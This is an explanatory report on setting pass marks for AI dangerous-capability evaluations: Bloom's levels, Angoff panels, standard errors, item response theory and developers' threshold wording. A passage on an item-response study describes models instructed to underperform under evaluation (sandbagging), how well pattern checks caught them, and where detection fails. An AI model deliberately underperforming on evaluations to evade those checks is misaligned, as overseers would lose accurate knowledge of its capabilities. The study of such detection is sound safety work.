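The 1956 *Taxonomy of Educational Objectives* orders its six levels from simple to complex, on the view that people generally need the lower levels to manage the higher ones, though it allows for exceptions. Exam scores can test a strict version of this idea, in which each level depends only on the one below it. Scores on neighbouring levels should then be closely correlated, and the correlation should weaken with distance. If neighbouring levels correlate at 0.8, for example, knowledge and application, which are two levels apart, should correlate at 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, and knowledge and analysis, which are three apart, at about 0.51. If a single general ability lay behind all six levels, the correlations would not weaken with distance in this way.

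Larsen and colleagues summarise the main tests of the taxonomy, most of which went against its strict version. In 1973, George Madaus and colleagues found that one underlying factor predicted performance at all six levels. A 1978 review by G. M. Seddon and a 1981 analysis by Hill and McGaw suggested that knowledge belongs to a separate structure. Hill and McGaw also found direct links between non-adjacent levels, such as comprehension and analysis. A 1966 study had found synthesis to be more complex than evaluation, the reverse of the published order.

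Some evidence supports the taxonomy. Gallini (1983), in *A General Approach for Testing for Correlated Errors in Longitudinal Data*, modelled the scores of sixth- to eighth-grade pupils in a gifted programme on a test of higher thinking skills. The results mostly fitted the taxonomy, with analysis coming before synthesis and evaluation. But this support is weak, because the study covered only gifted children and one test of higher-level thinking, while the taxonomy's order is supposed to begin with recall and hold for everyone.

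The 2001 revision took account of these findings by moving knowledge into its own dimension, putting "create" above "evaluate" and presenting the order as a loose one. Allen and Kay later assumed no order at all among analysing, evaluating and creating. An examiner who follows the evidence will therefore test each level that a role requires, because success at a high level doesn't prove that someone has the lower ones. When the skill is dangerous, the more important point is that poor recall doesn't prove that someone lacks the higher levels.

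### How often raters agree on a level

Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters choose the same level for 80% of questions and would match on 40% by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or 0.67.

Coders who have worked out their rules together agree with a kappa of about 0.7. Larsen and colleagues had three coders who practised on questions of their own and then discussed the real ones in batches of about 50. On the 159 questions that all three coded, kappa was 0.70 for the level and 0.68 for the kind of knowledge. In *Distractor Efficiency in an Item Pool for a Statistics Classroom Exam*, two authors sorted 164 questions into just three levels with a kappa of 0.67. In *Evaluating cognitive depth of AI-generated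 multiple-choice questions with Bloom's Taxonomy*, two evaluators reached 0.74 to 0.86, but these were weighted kappas, which give partial credit for near misses.

Teachers who haven't trained together do much worse. Karpen and Welch (2016), in *Assessing the Inter-Rater Reliability and Accuracy of Pharmacy Faculty's Bloom's Taxonomy Classifications*, asked faculty at a pharmacy college to sort six exam questions by Bloom's level. Reliability between raters was 0.25, and the faculty chose the correct level 46% of the time. The test was very small, but the faculty are more like the people who would sort a professional body's competencies than a research team is.

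Accuracy rose to 81.8% when Karpen and Welch merged the six levels into three. Part of that gain is automatic, because a rater guessing among three levels will be right more often than one guessing among six. Karpen and Welch also chose which levels to merge after seeing which ones the staff had confused. But *A Multidisciplinary Assessment of Faculty Accuracy and Reliability with Bloom's Taxonomy* tested the same three groups on 30 questions, with teachers from several disciplines, and again found better accuracy than with six levels.

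Three levels may therefore be as many as most panels can use reliably, but drafters need to state which skills belong in each level. Karpen and Welch put knowledge alone in the bottom group, comprehension and application in the middle, and analysis in the top. Lloret-Llinares and colleagues put comprehension in the bottom group and analysis in the middle. A skill at level 2 on one scale could be at level 1 or 3 on the other.

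Disagreements between coders are sometimes small. In *Associations between item characteristics and statistical performance*, three people coded 173 questions from paediatric exams. They were unanimous on 67% of judgements about subjective features, including Bloom's level, and 40% of all their disagreements were by one step in either Bloom's level or clinical relevance. A one-step difference could still decide whether a person or a model counts as having reached a standard.

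### Level and difficulty

A lower-level question can be harder than a higher-level one. For example, recalling the name of a rare enzyme can be harder than using a familiar formula to work out a dose. Difficulty may also depend on what the candidate can look up. *Assessment of factual recall and higher-order cognitive domains* compared closed-book and open-book medical exams and sorted the questions by level. Its hypothesis was that open books would raise scores most on "remember" questions. If that is right, evaluators who measure uplift over a search engine might expect less uplift on recall than on application.

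*Low-Stakes, Growth-Oriented Testing in Large-Enrollment General Chemistry 1* tested a different scheme, Marzano's taxonomy, whose levels run from retrieval through comprehension and analysis to the use of knowledge. The study placed students and questions on one scale, where a student has an even chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty matches the student's ability. It concluded that the taxonomy was hierarchical, but its evidence comes from one chemistry course, and a ranking by difficulty doesn't show that students must master one level before the next. Difficulty can also vary within a level, since a question writer can usually make an "analysis" question either hard or easy.

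A panel can't use Bloom's levels to set how difficult a test should be. It would have to try the questions out on people whose ability it already knew something about.

### Hands-on and interpersonal skill

The cognitive levels classify thinking, so they fit some parts of professional work badly. In the 2018 bioinformatics tables, a physician needs teamwork at the level of "knowledge" and a laboratory technician needs it at the level of "analysis". It's hard to say what teamwork at either level would look like in practice. The third version raised the physician's level to "application", which is more sensible but still gives little indication of how the physician should treat colleagues. *Mapping educational needs in bioinformatics in Brazil* (Velozo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) instead assigned teamwork and professional development to Bloom's affective domain, which concerns attitudes,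 values and motivation.

For hands-on skill, medical educators often use a pyramid that George Miller proposed in 1990. Its four levels are "knows", "knows how", "shows how" and "does". A physiotherapy student might know what a walking frame is for, explain how to fit one, fit one for an actor under observation, and fit them for patients in a clinic. Bloom's levels can describe the thinking in the first two, but even a written answer at Bloom's highest level demonstrates only "knows" or "knows how". The same limit applies to a chatbot that answers questions about laboratory technique, since its user still has to do the physical work. A model that can operate a computer may reach "does" for software tasks.

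In 1980, the brothers Stuart and Hubert Dreyfus proposed five stages of skill development, from a beginner who relies on rules to an expert who responds to a whole situation from experience. The three career levels for clinical research staff condense these stages. The Dreyfus stages are better than Bloom's taxonomy at expressing how much supervision someone needs, but they don't specify a task that an examiner could set.

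Allen and Kay tried the Dreyfus model and several others while drafting a competency framework for an Australian accounting body. They had about 2,500 possible competency statements, drawn from interviews with more than 50 accountants and from 19 existing frameworks. The revised Bloom's taxonomy gave them the most meaningful categories and was the easiest for educators to use. Many statements did not fit it, so Allen and Kay extended it and called the result BETR (Bloom's Extended Taxonomy Revised).

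BETR adds a level called "observe" below "remember", for taking in information through the senses. It also adds a fifth kind of knowledge, which covers a person's own habits of mind, other people's thoughts and feelings, and the assumptions behind a profession's way of working. For example, an accountant who must persuade a reluctant client needs to know what the client wants and fears, which the cognitive levels alone don't cover.

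The scheme also links each competency to suitable kinds of assessment. One of the accountants' competencies is to critique how useful a cash-flow statement is to different organisations. Allen and Kay class the action as "critiquing", which falls under "evaluate". The main knowledge it requires is why people prepare such statements and how cash flow fits into the way an organisation works. Their grid pairs the first with a written reflection, observation, an interview or a presentation, and the second with a short answer, an essay, an interview or a presentation. Only an interview or a presentation suits both, and the accounting body chose an interview.

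A small team built this grid for one profession, and Allen and Kay say it needs testing elsewhere. They also recommend assessing teamwork by watching people work in a team, because a written reflection is only a proxy for the skill.

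## From the list to a test and a passing mark

To turn an agreed list of competencies, with a level for each, into a test, an examiner still has to decide how many questions each competency gets and what score is good enough. The list and its weights largely determine the number of questions, but the passing score depends on how hard the questions turn out to be and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

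### Turning weights into questions

Suppose a panel has agreed on four competencies for entry-level AI research work, the kind of job that Anthropic has used to define a threshold, and has weighted them after surveying researchers. The blueprint for a 40-item test might look like this:

| Competency | Weight | Remember or understand | Apply | Analyse or higher | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and debugging code | 40% | 2 | 8 | 6 | 16 |
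| Running experiments | 30% | 2 | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| Interpreting results | 20% | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Planning the next experiment | 10% | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 100% | 4 | 16 | 20 | 40 |

Writing and debugging code has 40% of the weight, so it gets 16 of the 40 items. The examiner then divides those 16 among the levels the panel chose for that competency.

*Content validation for the Project Management Professional (PMP)® certification examination* (Henderson, 2000) describes a similar process at the Project Management Institute. An expert panel listed the tasks of the role, and 826 certified managers rated them for importance, relevance and the harm that might follow if a manager could not do them. The institute used these ratings to set the exam's weights. According to Henderson, most certification exams concentrate on application and analysis, because questions at those levels make candidates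 use their knowledge on a practical problem.

The finished questions may not match the blueprint. Tate (2020) asked three of a certification exam's top scorers to sort its questions by subject, and their answers differed substantially from the official specification (*Content Validity Evaluation of an Unnamed National Professional Organization Certification Exam*). Three people is a very small panel, but the check takes little effort, and evaluators could run it on an AI test before anyone relies on the scores.

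The blueprint doesn't determine whether the cut score should be 20, 26 or 35, and neither do the Bloom levels, which don't measure difficulty. Two examiners could follow the same blueprint and write tests of quite different difficulty, so someone has to look at the actual questions and judge how many a person at the required standard would get right. Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, stress that even a perfect panel with a perfect method would not find a "true" cut score, because a cut score expresses the judges' opinions.

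### The Angoff method

The best-known way to collect those opinions is the Angoff method, named after the American psychometrician William Angoff. A survey of 27 British medical schools found that more than half used it for the multiple-choice questions in their final exams.

The judges first agree on a description of a borderline candidate, someone who is only just competent. In the basic version that Ricker describes in a review of the method, each judge then imagines 100 such people and estimates how many would answer each question correctly. An estimate of 70 out of 100 becomes 0.70. The organisers add up each judge's estimates over all the questions and take the mean of these totals across the judges. Averaging the judges' estimates for each question first and then adding up the averages gives the same result:

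cut score = sum over all items of the judges' average estimate

If three judges give one question 0.50, 0.70 and 0.75, the question adds their average, 0.65, to the cut score. If the average over all 40 questions is also 0.65, the cut score is 40 × 0.65, or 26.

Many bodies use a modified version in which judges see each other's estimates, discuss the largest differences and rate again. Some also show the judges how real candidates performed.

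Predicting what an imaginary person would do is harder than judging work one can see, so Zieky and Perie recommend a "reality check" against the scores of real test takers. A company could do this for entry-level AI research by giving the test to new employees whose managers consider them barely adequate. There is no comparable group of amateurs who are just capable of a biological attack, so judges could still set a passing mark for that threshold, but nobody could check it this way.

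### How much panels differ

Two similar panels can set very different cut scores for the same test. Ho, Abu Kassim and colleagues (2025), in *Standard setting for dental knowledge tests*, divided 12 dental lecturers at a Malaysian university into two panels of six, matched for experience, rank and specialism. Both panels rated the same 20 multiple-choice questions in three rounds, with a discussion before the last round. The panels' average cut scores were 49% and 66%. On a 40-item test, that gap would be between six and seven items.

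The judges within each panel agreed well on these questions, with reliabilities of 0.87 and 0.80 (1 is perfect). So good agreement within a panel is little evidence that another panel would set the same cut score. The two panels' cut scores were closer on ten short-answer questions, at 52% and 57%. All the judges were new to the method and had no data on student performance, so the study may overstate how much experienced panels differ.

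*Variability in passing standards for graduation-level knowledge questions across UK Medical Schools*, by Taylor, Gurnell and colleagues, reports a larger comparison. They sent the same questions to British medical schools in two successive years, and each school set its own passing mark by the Angoff method or a related one. The gap between the strictest and most lenient schools was 14.5 percentage points among 19 schools in the first year and 25 points among 26 schools in the second. On a 40-item test, 25 points would be ten items. But outliers account for much of these gaps, and the middle half of the schools were within about six points of each other each year.

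Schools that were strict in the first year tended to be strict in the second, with a correlation of 0.57. Adding more judges from the same school would do little to reduce this lasting part of the difference between schools.

Schools also use the name "Angoff" for different procedures. *Standard setting in Australian medical schools* found that schools differed in whether judges had a practice session, when judges saw the answers and how much they could discuss. *Angoff anchor statements* points out that judges may respond differently when asked what a borderline candidate "would" do and what one "should" do, and that they may not all have the same kind of candidate in mind.

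Other studies are more encouraging. *Consistency between inter-institutional panels using a three-level Angoff-standard setting* found that panels from independent dental schools gave similar ratings when they judged licensing exams for foreign-trained dentists in Sweden. Ho and colleagues cite a 2015 study of nine American teacher-licensing tests, each rated by two panels of 14 to 23 judges, which found minimal differences between the panels. They suggest that panels in some of the earlier studies were consistent because the judges knew how difficult candidates had found each question.

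Showing judges candidates' results can also mislead them. In a 2009 experiment that Ho and colleagues describe, judges changed their estimates considerably after seeing the results, even when the researchers had altered them. Judges on a panel may therefore agree because they are all copying the same figures.

Practice also helps judges agree. *Using the Angoff method to set a standard on mock exams* reports on a Korean panel that rated two mock nursing exams. The judges' estimates had a standard deviation of more than 20 points for 36 questions on the first exam, but for only three on the second.

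*Insights into the Angoff method* used simulated panels to estimate how many judges a panel needs. It recommends at least 15 judges for a test of 80 or more items and at least 20 for a test with as few as 15 items. A 40-item AI test would therefore need roughly 15 to 20 judges, who may be hard to find in a narrow field such as chemical weapons design.

Adding judges reduces random errors but not errors the judges share. *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* compared judges' estimates with the success rates that a statistical model predicted for borderline candidates, and found a mean error of 0.14 per question. If errors of that size went in random directions, they would mostly cancel over 40 questions, leaving the cut score wrong by about 0.9 questions (0.14 × √40). If they all went in the same direction, it would be wrong by 5.6 questions.

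The bookmark method is easier for the judges because they don't have to estimate a probability for every question. The organisers order the questions from easiest to hardest, using results from people who have already answered them, and each judge marks the point where a borderline candidate would start to get them wrong. But the method only works if enough people have taken the test to put the questions in order, so it is of little use for a new test of a rare skill.

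### Cut scores on existing AI tests

There appears to be no published case of an Angoff or bookmark panel setting the cut score for an AI system's own test. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest example, a medical benchmark from the Chinese company Alibaba. The benchmark has 2,500 clinical cases, and each answer is marked against 30 yes-or-no criteria written for that case.

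To choose a cut score, Zheng and colleagues had physicians answer 285 of the cases, and a separate group of physicians marked the answers. The average answer met 10.19 of the 30 criteria, so the team set the cut at 10. A model's answer gets no credit if it meets fewer than 10 criteria, and more credit the more criteria it meets beyond 10.

Zheng and colleagues cite the borderline-group method, in which judges identify candidates who are only just competent and examiners use their scores to set the cut. But to set their own cut, they averaged the answers of all the physicians, whether borderline or not. The median answer met nine criteria, so at least half of the physicians' own answers fell below the cut. This average is a reasonable point of comparison with physicians, but, as they acknowledge, it doesn't mark the minimum for safe practice.

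Across 11 models and 2,500 cases, 2,608 answers (about 9% of the total) met eight or nine criteria, just short of the passing mark of 10. Lowering the mark to 8 would have passed all of them.

Other researchers use the passing mark from a human exam. *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?* (2025) compared models' scores with the passing mark for certificates in privacy and AI governance, which is 300 on a scale that goes up to 500. The paper estimates that this mark corresponds to between 66% and 83% of questions correct, so a model that answers 75% correctly could pass or fail. The mark was also set for the human exam's purpose, which may have little to do with severe harm.

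### When a score is close to the cut

Suppose the panel for the 40-item test has set the cut at 26, and a model scores 24. The model may still reach the threshold, because the 40 items are only a sample of the questions the examiner could have asked, and on another 40 it might have scored 27.

The standard error measures how much the score would typically vary from one such sample to another. If the items are independent and the model has the same chance of success on each, then:

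standard error = √(n × p × (1 − p)) = √(40 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 3.1 items

Here n is the number of items and p is the share the model got right. A score of 24 is less than one standard error below the passing mark, so it doesn't rule out that the model has reached the threshold.

A common rule for deciding whether a model's score is far enough below the cut of 26 is to require one-sided 95% confidence. This means adding 1.645 standard errors to the score and checking that the total is still below 26.

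| Score | Standard error | Score plus 1.645 standard errors | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 3.10 | 29.1 | Not ruled out |
| 21 | 3.16 | 26.2 | Not ruled out |
| 20 | 3.16 | 25.2 | Ruled out |

The model would have to score 20 or less. This calculation uses the normal approximation, but an exact one gives the same answer. A model with a true success rate exactly at the 65% cut would score 20 or less 3.6% of the time and 21 or less 7% of the time.

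Under this rule, a model that scores 26 or more reaches the threshold, and a score from 21 to 25 is inconclusive. A longer test makes that range proportionally narrower. On a 400-item test with a cut of 260, a model that again got 60% right would score 240, with a standard error of 9.8. Adding 1.645 standard errors gives 256, which is below the cut, so the developer could rule the threshold out.

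A longer test would not reduce errors unrelated to the choice of items. If a slightly more lenient panel had set the cut at 24, the same model would have reached the threshold. Better elicitation might also have raised its score.

Grading can add errors too, especially when another AI model marks the answers. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested AI graders on essays from a Brazilian exam, with a passing mark of 600 points. The strictest of the cheaper graders wrongly failed 56% of all the essays. After the researchers corrected for its strictness using 100 essays with known scores, it still misclassified 26% of the essays, wrongly failing 10% and wrongly passing 16%. A grader can therefore be right on average but unreliable for decisions about individual essays.

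### What each mistake costs

Moving a passing mark reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other. Zieky and Perie give the example of a licensing test for airline pilots, where passing an incompetent pilot is clearly worse than failing a competent one. The examiner should therefore set the mark high. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the worse mistake is to treat a capable model as harmless, so the same reasoning leads to a low mark.

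Setting the mark too low also causes problems. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) warns that an overly strict evaluation could restrict useful models for no reason, and that people may then stop trusting it before a real danger appears.

A developer can make the trade-off explicit. Let M be the cost of missing a dangerous capability, F the cost of unnecessary safeguards, and q the probability that the model is at or above the threshold. Adding safeguards is the cheaper choice on average when q × M is greater than (1 − q) × F, which is the same as:

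q > F / (F + M)

If missing the capability would be 19 times as bad as acting on a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability that the model has it exceeds 5%. If missing it would be 99 times as bad, the developer should act above 1%.

The 95% rule suits the first case only roughly, because q also depends on what the developer knew before the test, such as how a slightly weaker model performed. A 99% rule would be closer for the second case, and the model in the example would then have to score 18 or less instead of 20 or less.

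It's hard to put a figure on M for a catastrophe, but a developer that chooses a 95% rule has judged how bad one kind of error is relative to the other, even if it hasn't written that judgement down. Publishing the ratio would at least let outsiders disagree with it.

### Averages and missing skills

A total score lets strength in one competency make up for weakness in another, which Zieky and Perie call compensatory scoring. On the hypothetical AI research test, a model that got every planning question wrong and everything else right would score 36 out of 40, far above the cut. The alternative is conjunctive scoring, in which a candidate must reach a separate cut in every area. Zieky and Perie recommend it where compensation makes no sense. For example, reading English well doesn't make up for being unable to speak it.

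Averages can be especially misleading when a task consists of steps that must all succeed. Suppose a model's success rates on five steps are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The average is 0.74, which looks strong. But if the steps are independent and the model gets one attempt at each, the chance that it completes the whole chain is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 0.066

That is about 7%. If the developer's concern is a model acting alone, the average greatly overstates the danger.

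If a person takes over the weak step and succeeds 90% of the time, the chance of completing the whole chain rises to 59%. In that case, the developer should require from the model only the skills that the person in the threat model lacks, rather than every competency.

Conjunctive scoring also makes the result depend more on chance. A capable model with a 95% chance of reaching each of five separate cuts has only a 77% chance of reaching them all. Licensing exams unfairly fail some good candidates this way, but those candidates can usually try again. A dangerous-capability evaluation would make the capable model look safe almost a quarter of the time. Separate cuts therefore need enough items in each area to measure it reliably, and the four planning items in the example blueprint would be far too few.

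Some tests combine the two rules. *EverydayBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on everyday digital work, counts a task as complete if the overall score is at least 85% and no component scores below 3 out of 5. The choice of rule affected how the systems compared. One of the 19 systems ranked seventeenth by average score but eighth by the share of tasks it completed. Moving the overall cut between 75% and 90% had little effect on the ranking. A stable ranking is useful for a leaderboard, but it doesn't show a developer whether a particular model is above a capability threshold.

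### Item response theory

A count of correct answers treats every question alike. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimates how able each test taker is and how difficult each question is, and puts both on one scale. A common version is the two-parameter model:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test taker's ability and b is the difficulty of the question. When they are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The discrimination, a, is how sharply that chance rises with ability. If a = 1.5, a test taker whose ability is one unit above the question's difficulty has an 82% chance of answering correctly, and at three units above, the chance is 99%.

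In the simpler Rasch model, every question has the same discrimination. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025), a textbook on AI evaluation, covers both versions. Truong and Koyejo point out that an AI agent's estimated ability partly reflects the software around the model, such as its tools and search strategy. A developer that changed that software would have to estimate the ability again.

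The theory also shows where on the scale a test measures well. The information a question gives about ability is:

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

A question provides the most information about a test taker who has an even chance of answering it correctly, and very little about one who is almost certain to get it right. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. For 40 questions with discrimination a = 1.5 and difficulties at the cut, the standard error is about 0.2 for a test taker at the cut and 1.0 for one three units above it, so the test is about five times less precise for the stronger test taker.

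Licensing exams deliberately focus on the passing mark. Henderson explains that certification exams serve an either/or decision and usually don't try to separate very good candidates from excellent ones. An examiner who only has to decide whether someone is competent learns the most from questions whose difficulty is near the passing mark. If an AI model answers nearly all of them correctly, that is good evidence that it is above the mark but poor evidence of how far above. A developer with two thresholds, such as OpenAI, would need a separate set of harder questions for the higher one.

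The same problem affects tests built for AI. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses a Rasch model to place test items for language models on a scale of difficulty. It warns that the scale may have too few useful items for a model much stronger or weaker than those used to build it. This is likely to happen with new frontier models.

The main practical advantage for a capability threshold is that the passing mark can be a point on the ability scale instead of a number of correct answers. Examiners could then replace questions that had leaked into training data and keep the same standard, as long as they had measured the new questions' difficulty on the same scale.

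### Item response theory on safety benchmarks

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) is the largest application of these methods to AI safety tests so far. The team, which includes researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, collected answers from 192 language models to eight benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. These benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones and tell the truth. So "ability" in this study mostly means how models tend to behave, and the results don't measure how capable a model is of causing harm.

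Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark and looked at how the AI models' eight ability estimates were related. Three underlying factors explained 77% of the variation: how strictly an AI model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. The team is confident of at least two factors and less sure of the third.

Models that did well on two benchmarks of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a third that tests whether they answer harmless requests that look harmful, with correlations of about −0.7. If all three were averaged, the scores would partly cancel out, and a model could raise its average on the whole set by refusing more of everything. Anyone combining competencies into one total for a dangerous-capability evaluation should check for the same problem before setting a passing mark.

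The team also made the tests much shorter. Three sets of 25 items, one for each factor, estimated the models' standing with less error than random sets of the same size, though the improvement for contextual harm was tiny. When a computer chose each item based on the model's earlier answers, about ten items were enough to estimate the score on several benchmarks. The advantage over random selection shrank as the tests got longer, and with 50 items, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

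Short tests of this kind would let a developer check a model many times during training. They would not be enough to rule out that the model has crossed a threshold, because a shortened test can at best reproduce the result of the full benchmark and so misses any dangerous skill the full benchmark leaves out.

The third use was to detect sandbagging. The researchers told some models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either on every item or only on some. They then looked for unlikely patterns of answers, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones. At a threshold that flagged 10% of ordinary models, this method caught at least 80% of the runs in which a model was more cautious on only some items. It caught only 35% of the runs in which the model was more cautious on every item, because such a model looks much like a different model that is always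 cautious.

Comparing a model's ability with an earlier estimate for the same model caught 84% of the runs in which the change lasted throughout. Together, the two checks caught at least 94% of sandbagging runs. But a developer testing a model for the first time has no earlier estimate. The models in the study were following instructions, and the researchers note that a model trained to deceive might be harder to catch. They did not test whether the method would catch a model that hid a dangerous skill by getting questions wrong on purpose.

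The small number of test takers is another limitation. Exam boards often have thousands of candidates, but there are far fewer language models, and many are closely related. This made the estimates of discrimination unstable. When the researchers split the models into two halves, the 25 most discriminating items on one benchmark kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the other half. A statistical correction that pulls extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 68%. A dangerous-capability test would probably have even less data, since few models are close to the threshold and developers may not share their results.

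Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not set a cut score for safe or dangerous behaviour on any of their scales. They describe the 10% false-alarm rate in their check for unlikely answer patterns as "a policy choice".

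## Choosing the dangerous skills and wording the threshold

Every method in the last section starts from an existing list of skills. A profession can usually supply one because its members do the work every day. For a dangerous-capability evaluation, someone must first decide which skills would make a model dangerous, then word a threshold so that testers can tell when a model has reached it.

### How developers word their thresholds

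The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science or engineering degree, to obtain and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. A model reaches the higher one, which concerns novel weapons, if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic adds in footnotes that such a team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and that there might be hundreds of such specialists.

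OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability is similar. A model reaches it if it can give a novice "meaningful" help in creating a known type of threat. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The wording dates from April 2025, and OpenAI has since said it will revise the framework.

Google's thresholds also rely on human comparisons. In 2025 its framework described biological attackers by their resources rather than their training. One of its research thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at a comparable cost.

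| Threshold | Human comparison | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | How much help is "significant" |
| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons | A team of recent PhDs, and the specialist it lacks | Which of the specialist's skills the team lacks |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | A novice | How much help is "meaningful" |
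| OpenAI, AI self-improvement, High | A mid-career research engineer | What such an engineer does |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | None | How many well-defended systems count as "many" |

The novice in these thresholds is the person who receives help, whereas the research engineer is the person whose work the model would do. Evaluators therefore need a list of the skills the novice already has, so that they can leave those out of the test, and a list of everything the engineer's job involves. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons requires both kinds of list, because the skills that matter are those that the specialist has and the team lacks, but Anthropic publishes neither.

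A "basic technical background" also covers very different people, such as a biology graduate and a civil engineer, who would need help with different things. An evaluation that recruited biologists might find little uplift from a model that would help the engineer a great deal. OpenAI's wording is slightly narrower, because it requires the background to be relevant.

The companies don't choose the same subjects either. OpenAI has two thresholds for cybersecurity, while Anthropic's table of thresholds has no separate entry for it. OpenAI tracks a subject only if it meets five criteria:

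- there is a plausible route from the capability to severe harm;
- evaluators can measure the capability;
- the harm would be severe, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
- nobody could cause the same harm with the tools available in about 2021;
- the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

The second criterion excludes from the main list any danger that nobody can yet measure, although OpenAI has a separate category for subjects that need more research. The company also plans to use its biological evaluations as indicators for chemical weapons, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. That saves effort, but chemists and biologists have different competencies, and a model could be better at one subject than the other.

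### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Naming a job at least gives drafters a starting point. Anthropic's threshold for AI research once named one, but several revisions have made it depend less on what a model can do. In October 2024, the company added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025, it split this into two levels, one for fully automating entry-level research work and one for a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. Its thresholds no longer include the entry-level wording.

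Under the July 2026 policy, there are two ways to reach the threshold. Models could become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. Or the speed of AI progress could double, which Anthropic defines as two years' progress in one, plausibly because of automated research. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improved threefold in a year, normal progress would be ninefold (3 × 3) and doubled progress would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

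Anthropic has had to clarify this twice. Readers of the February 2026 version could have taken it to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is a lower bar, since doubling the research effort doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. In July the company decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools made progress much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall rate stayed constant or fell. By that rule, the same model could take one company over the threshold and leave another below it if the second were short of computer chips, so a list of competencies can't settle whether the threshold has been crossed.

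Anthropic has since concluded that it has reached the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner and Beacon Bot, 2026) reports that the company stated this on 10 November in an amendment to its share prospectus. It based the conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, in the safety report for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner and Beacon Bot point out that both statements can be true, because the safety report's is about a single model and the prospectus's is about where the company's research is heading.

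Anthropic concedes the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and suggests it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure. A competency list for an entry-level AI researcher could provide one. Testers could check a model against the list without estimating how fast the field would have moved in the model's absence.

The consequences of reaching a threshold have changed too. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI, explains that the first version of the policy committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company does not promise to follow the recommendations if others don't. Reaching the research threshold still triggers an outside review if the company's published risk report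 omits important information. Whether Anthropic must also delay depends partly on what competitors are doing.

### How few thresholds are measurable

Vague wording is common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Thresholds often relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, even a qualitative one.

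Anthropic had the highest overall score (34%), and the median was 18%. On analysing and evaluating risk, the median was 17%, and a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored only 39%. The scores measure whether a company wrote a commitment down, not whether the commitment is good or the company keeps it, and the scoring required some subjective judgement.

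Since that assessment, Anthropic has rewritten its policy, and its research threshold now contains several numbers. Its threshold for known weapons still depends on the word "significantly". Even with numbers, the research threshold was not easy to judge, because Anthropic had to compare its progress with the rate it would have expected without AI's help, which nobody can observe.

Stelling and colleagues want each company to choose measurable signs of danger and commit in advance to how strong its safeguards must be when those signs appear. A model's scores on a list of competencies could serve as such signs. But the list would have to include the right competencies, and most companies scored near zero on looking for risks they had not already identified.

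### From a decision to a threshold

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, a paper from the security company Pattern Labs, describes a four-step method for turning a general worry into a threshold. Evaluators identify the decision the test will inform, describe the threat, identify the capabilities critical to it, and then set the level at which each capability becomes dangerous. The paper's running example is whether to allow the release of an AI system that might help software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure.

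The decision comes first because it limits every later step. In the example, experts will study the results before anyone decides, and the decision-maker cares only about the coming year and its jurisdiction. If that jurisdiction has no nuclear plants, evaluators can ignore attacks on them.

Next, the evaluators narrow the threat model to specific scenarios. They might ask whether the developers already know the infrastructure and which industries are at risk. In the example, they settle on insiders, meaning developers who work for the organisations they might attack.

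The third step replaces a profession's list of competencies. Most attacks require several capabilities, and the paper recommends testing the few that would make a critical difference to the attacker. These usually remove a bottleneck, handle the hardest part of the work or let the attacker operate on a much larger scale. In the paper's example, the attackers are insiders, who can already program, know their own systems and have little need to research the target from outside. The example therefore focuses on moving from one system to another inside the network while still being able to run harmful code.

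For the last step, the example sets the threshold at a system whose code does this and causes damage in 10% of attempts. Evaluators can test against the security products that local rules require infrastructure operators to use, which makes the result relevant to the decision, but they would have to repeat the test when those products change.

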